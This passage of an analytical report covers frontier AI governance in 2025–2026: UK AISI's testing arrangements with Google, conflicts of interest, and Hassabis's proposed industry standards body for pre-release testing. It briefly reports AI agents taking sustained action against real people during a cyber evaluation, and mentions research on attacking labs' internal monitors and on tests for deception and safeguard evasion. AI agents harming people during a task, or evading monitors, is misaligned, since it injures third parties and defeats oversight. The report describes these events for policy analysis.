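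It is much harder to find out what UK AISI learned from Gemini 3. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) summarises outside tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but credits them only to "third party evaluator(s)". The chemical and biological testers found that the model might save time for technically trained users, but gave less trained users little help and sometimes made things worse for them. The radiological and nuclear testers rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

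According to Google, the outside testers chose their own methods. But they tested an earlier version of the model, which Google judged similar enough, and Google wrote the summary of their findings. Readers cannot tell whether UK AISI was one of these testers, or check Google's conclusion that the outside results agreed with its own.

UK AISI has been more open about other companies' models. Eight days after the Gemini 3 launch, it published a post on its alignment tests of several Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In 2026 it reported on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and the Chinese model Kimi K3. No post title or summary on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 mentions a Gemini model, although studies that compare several models may include Gemini. This may be because Google agreed to less publicity than its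 rivals did, or because the institute chose to write about the models whose abilities worried it most.

Outside testing seems to have become routine at Google. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has separate sections on independent tests for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and manipulation.

The research MoU's contribution is also hard to see. In February 2026 UK AISI published a pilot study, carried out with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI models raise productivity in common workplace tasks. In May it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and in July it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use. All three are close to the MoU's topics, but the institute's summaries do not mention Google DeepMind.

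*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the company's trial of tests inside cryptographically secure environments. In principle, these let outside testers put secret questions to a secret model without either side handing its material to the other. This could ease the problem of model access that the 2023 paper raised for its AI Safety Project, at least for tests that don't require studying a model's internal workings.

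### Who sets the terms

The main objection to these arrangements is that testing is voluntary, so a developer can decide when the institute gets a model, which version it gets and how closely its staff may examine it. An institute that wants to see the next model also has a reason not to annoy the developer.

Kahn asked Google DeepMind whether UK AISI could stay objective about a company that was now its research partner. William Isaac, the company's director of responsibility, did not directly answer, but said that the research was "a separate kind of relationship" from the institute's other dealings with the company. It would deal with future questions instead of present models, no money would change hands, and the researchers would publish their results. Publication is a good safeguard for the research because outsiders can check it for bias, but it does not help with the safety tests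 if their results stay private.

Events in autumn 2026 showed that a third party could also change the terms. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. A senior official explained the policy by saying "they're American companies". The administration reversed the request 17 days after Politico's story, according to a Telegraph report covered in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

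These accounts do not name Google among the companies that received the request, but the official's reason applies equally to Google. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google LLC of Mountain View, California, signed the wider MoU. If Washington made the same request to Google, DSIT would have no means of enforcing the promise of priority access.

A law would strengthen Britain's position but not give it complete control. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain, but a company that could not satisfy both governments might then release its model there late or not at all.

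The best argument for voluntary access is that it gave the state expertise it lacked in 2023. UK AISI has since hired skilled researchers for less than companies would pay them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), citing DSIT's annual report, credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect. Britain would have needed people with these skills even if it had passed a law in 2023, and the institute's researchers learned much of their work on models that companies chose to share.

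But even these experts can lose control of a test. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. The testers had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they ran. It was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Companies therefore have some legitimate reasons to set conditions on how a government handles their models.

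### Testing a supplier's models

The wider MoU raises a different conflict of interest because it combines safety testing with a possible sale. DSIT might help bring Gemini into government departments while one of its own directorates tests whether Gemini is safe. Kahn reported that the government's AI team was already trying out Extract, a Gemini-powered tool that turns old planning documents into digital data in 40 seconds instead of two hours. Officials who have promoted such tools may not welcome a report that the model behind them is dangerous.

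DSIT anticipated part of this problem. Under the MoU's procurement clause, taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google in any competition for government work. The MoU creates no financial commitments, and both sides say they do not intend to do anything that would create a conflict of interest in future procurement.

The clause helps Google's competitors but does little to protect UK AISI from pressure. A department can run a fair competition and still be reluctant to publish bad news about the winner. But a government that relies on Gemini also has more reason to look for flaws in it, since they would harm the government's own services. UK AISI could reassure the public by publishing its findings on any model the government buys, but the wider MoU does not require this.

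Like Google, Microsoft is a large software supplier to governments and also works with UK AISI. In May 2026 the institute announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

### The partnership with South Korea

On 27 April 2026 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, as part of the National Partnerships for AI programme. *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) is mainly about science and talent. Google will open an AI Campus in its Seoul offices, where Korean researchers can work with the company's experts and use its scientific models. The company will also explore internships for Korean students.

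The post has one sentence on safety work with the government. Following the Seoul commitments, the company will collaborate with the Korean AI Safety Institute "on research and best practices". This goes slightly further than the commitments, which did not name a particular institute. But the company does not promise the institute access to frontier models or give any research topics or timetable.

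The British agreements are more specific than the Korean partnership, but they followed two years of testing, and the Korean partnership may become more specific too. So far, Google DeepMind has told Korea's biologists which models they may be able to use, but it has not given the country's safety researchers the same information.

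## The four proposals in 2026 and Demis Hassabis's plan for a US-led standards body

Of the four institutions proposed in the 2023 paper, the Commission on Frontier AI has the closest counterparts today. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which was published in full in January 2025 and again in February 2026. About a hundred experts write it under Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper. About thirty countries name advisers to comment on the drafts. Like the IPCC's assessments, the report gives governments evidence but no policy recommendations.

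In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General proposed its forty members after an open call for candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity. Governments therefore have less control over the membership than at the IPCC, which should reduce the political pressure that Ho and colleagues feared. The appointments were still politically contested, with the United States voting against them in February 2026.

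Together, these bodies do most of the Commission's job. The Safety Report concentrates on risks, while the UN panel also covers opportunities. Keeping up with the field is still a problem, as anticipated in the paper. Two shorter updates to the Safety Report came out in autumn 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. Bengio's role links the Safety Report to the paper, but isn't evidence that the paper led to either body.

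The AI Safety Project has a looser equivalent in the network of government AI institutes that nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024. Members have tested models together, partly to learn why different testers get different results. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ho and colleagues imagined one large project with its own engineers and computing power, and the network has neither. The Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI started in 2025 with Canada's institute, Amazon, Anthropic and others, is closer to the proposal in funding. It gives grants to researchers where they already work, which reduces the risk, raised in the paper, of drawing them away from companies.

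Nobody has built the Frontier AI Collaborative. Current AI, the initiative from the Paris summit, pays for public-interest projects but does not buy frontier models for poor countries. Access has spread mostly because developers such as China's Moonshot let anyone download their models. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that President Xi Jinping also offered developing countries Chinese AI technology and training in July 2026. A country that downloads a model doesn't have to promise anything in return, whereas the Collaborative might have required it to.

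Of the four proposals, the Advanced AI Governance Organisation is the least fulfilled. The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly discussion meeting with no power to set standards. The European Union has binding rules for its own market, and governments still control chip exports separately or in small groups. No international body checks whether countries regulate frontier AI well, or helps countries with few specialists do so. In September 2026, 21 countries and the EU were still calling for international oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

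### Hassabis's essay

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body to test frontier models before release. He published the essay in his own name, not on the Google DeepMind blog. Google had already proposed a body with the same basic structure in a June policy paper, according to Thomas (2026) in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

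Hassabis thinks artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is probably only a few years away. He argues that companies and countries are competing so hard that progress is outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology.

The US government gave Hassabis another reason in June, when it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

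His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers must belong to it, and its rules bind them with the force of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, can change those rules. A broker who loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Hassabis argues that the industry should pay most of the new body's costs because the body would need world-class experts and a lot of computing power. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year and points out that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. There is also a political reason. Kahn observes that the Trump administration did not want a licensing regime and was more likely to approve a self-regulatory body that started with voluntary tests.

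The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that most members would be independent, and that he had in mind people such as winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The federal government would oversee the body, but the essay does not name an agency.

### How the tests would work

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The process would then go like this:

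1. The lab voluntarily shares a new model up to 30 days before release.
2. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help where national security is involved. Other tests look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. After release, the lab works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.
4. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", passing them becomes a condition of releasing a frontier model in the US market.

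The standards body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. At first it would develop them with the labs, but later it would write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Google DeepMind had raised this problem before the Bletchley summit.

The 30 days in Hassabis's plan is a maximum, so a lab could hand over a model two days before release and still follow the rule. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes an order of 2 June that already provided for voluntary government access of up to 30 days. Hassabis's main additions were a permanent staff of testers and a route to compulsory tests.

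A lab would gain little by passing the tests until they became compulsory. Hassabis told Axios that the frontier label would be a "nice, prestige kind of asset to have", but a lab would earn it by building a capable model, whether or not that model was safe. A separate mark for models that had passed would be a better reward.

The moving threshold could also exempt dangerous models. Suppose a model released in 2026 can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. By 2028 the best models may be far ahead, and the body may have raised its benchmarks to match. A new model with the same ability might then be exempt because it is below the frontier, although the pathogen is just as deadly. Hassabis warned that dangerous abilities could reach open-source models within 18 months. The body could avoid this gap by keeping a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability alongside the moving one.

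### Coordinating a slowdown

Hassabis writes that the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the situation were serious enough. This is the most ambitious power he proposes for it, but he covers it in only part of a sentence and does not explain what would trigger a slowdown or who would decide.

Such a power could solve the problem of labs using their rivals' releases to justify their own, which Google's Frontier Safety Framework allows Google to do. If all the labs slowed down together, none could use that justification.

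But each lab would want proof that the others had slowed down. A body that sees models only in the last month before release could not provide that proof, because most of the relevant work happens earlier, inside the companies. The body would need to know about large training runs, perhaps through the registers or data-centre inspections that Ho and colleagues discussed in 2023. Thomas goes further than Hassabis and would have the body audit data selection, training, and models that developers use only internally.

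American antitrust law is another obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate it. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety work. He suggests that until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act to protect a voluntary agreement among the companies.

### Compared with the 2023 Governance Organisation

Hassabis's body would do some of the work of the Advanced AI Governance Organisation, but its members would be companies instead of states.

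| | Governance Organisation (2023) | Standards body (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | States | Frontier labs, voluntarily at first |
| Who leads | An international organisation | A mostly independent board under US federal oversight |
| What the standards cover | The most advanced models, through national regulation | Individual frontier models and the conduct of their developers |
| What it monitors | Possibly whether states comply, by methods from self-reporting to inspections | What models can do shortly before release, and critical weaknesses afterwards |
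| Why take part | Access to members' markets, models or computing power | Prestige, and later access to the US market |
| Help for other countries | Support for applying the standards | None specified, but Hassabis hopes for shared international standards |

The 2026 plan is much easier to start because it needs no treaty and most of the companies it would cover are in the United States. It also relies less on nuclear-style inspection, because the body would test the models directly.

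Other countries, however, would lose most of the influence that the 2023 plan gave them. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Hassabis compared his proposed body to the IAEA when talking to peers. The comparison fits the body's technical work, but states belong to the IAEA and vote in it, whereas a government in Africa or Asia would have no seat on the board Hassabis described.

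### Who pays and who decides

The essay drew support from Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and rivals such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it "thoughtful". The main criticism was that companies would pay their own regulator.

FINRA's record gives the critics some evidence. FINRA can mark high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it marked none in the first year. Kahn cites SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that advises securities litigators, which found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules.

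Hassabis's answer is a board with an independent majority. That is probably not enough, because FINRA already has one, with 12 public governors against 10 from the industry by Thomas's count. Thomas suggests stronger protections, such as charging the companies that supply computing power instead of the labs, so that no single lab could threaten to withhold its money. The government supervisor could also write a rule itself if the body failed to produce a good one. This protection matters most, because it gives someone outside the industry the final decision.

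Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would rather have the government in charge from the start. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model immediately. Thomas replies that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a private board may be better protected from politics. The argument is reasonable, but the same president would still control the agency that supervises the board.

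Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones, with independent audits. Hassabis wrote only that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests worked. He set no deadline and did not say who would judge whether the tests worked. Thomas thinks binding rules and compulsory membership would need an act of Congress, in which case the body could not make this change alone.

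### Foreign companies and China

Hassabis wants the framework to apply to frontier models from any country, whether or not their weights are public. Foreign companies' incentive to take the test would depend on how they do business, and those that sell access to their models through American cloud services would have a strong reason to take it once it became compulsory. Kahn compares this to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions many other countries' regulators follow in practice.

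A developer that gives its weights away has much less to lose. Thomas would therefore put the duty on American businesses, which could use only versions of such models listed on a government register. He admits that a determined individual could still obtain an unregistered model. Kahn points out that market access also would not influence a government that builds a model for its own army. The body might keep the pathogen model off the American market but could not stop a foreign developer from publishing it elsewhere.

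Foreign companies would also have to follow rules they had no vote on. Thomas defends this as normal, arguing that foreign companies that list their shares in New York follow rules they did not write. He adds that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests. His argument works for rules about the American market, but it doesn't justify treating them as global rules.

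China's alternative is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025 and which would be open to all countries. Xi promoted it again at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, days after Hassabis's essay, and argued that no single country should dominate AI. China has its own reasons for wanting to host such a body, but the offer will appeal to countries that would have no vote in an American one.

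Hassabis presents the American body as a "starting point" for shared international standards. Kellerman, in *AI*, explains that Hassabis chose to begin in one country because getting countries to cooperate is very difficult, and this is better than not beginning at all. Google's June paper offers a more definite plan, in which each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' results. This could work between the United States and Britain, which both have government testers. But it is hard to imagine Washington accepting Chinese tests of a Chinese model's hacking ability without some way to check them.

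### From the essay to a planned body

Hassabis sought support for the plan before publishing it. According to an account of the Wall Street Journal's report, he briefed European officials and other lab leaders, and early in the summer he discussed the plan with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology adviser. He hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

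Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Bessent had helped develop, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. The SEC would supervise the new regulator. Thomas doubted that choice because the SEC knows how to oversee self-regulatory bodies but lacks the technical staff to judge whether a model could help with a biological attack.

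On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). A Google spokesperson said that Hassabis would put more effort into scientific breakthroughs and the future of artificial general intelligence. The change leaves him room to work on the standards body, but Google did not say that he changed jobs to found it.

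The government's part of the plan then stalled. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against the idea. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did more.

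On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported that the companies planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have launched it by early December.

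The planned Authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. It would define how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary safety commitments, which could make promises like those made at Seoul easier to check. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of this testing. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although Hassabis had wanted open-source representatives on the board.

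The biggest change is that the Authority would have no government oversight. Hassabis had proposed a body that answered to the federal government, and the comparison with FINRA depended on that. Stan reported that the founders had not yet set out any enforcement powers. Without a supervisor or a law behind it, the Authority could expel a company that ignored its standards but could not stop it from releasing its model.
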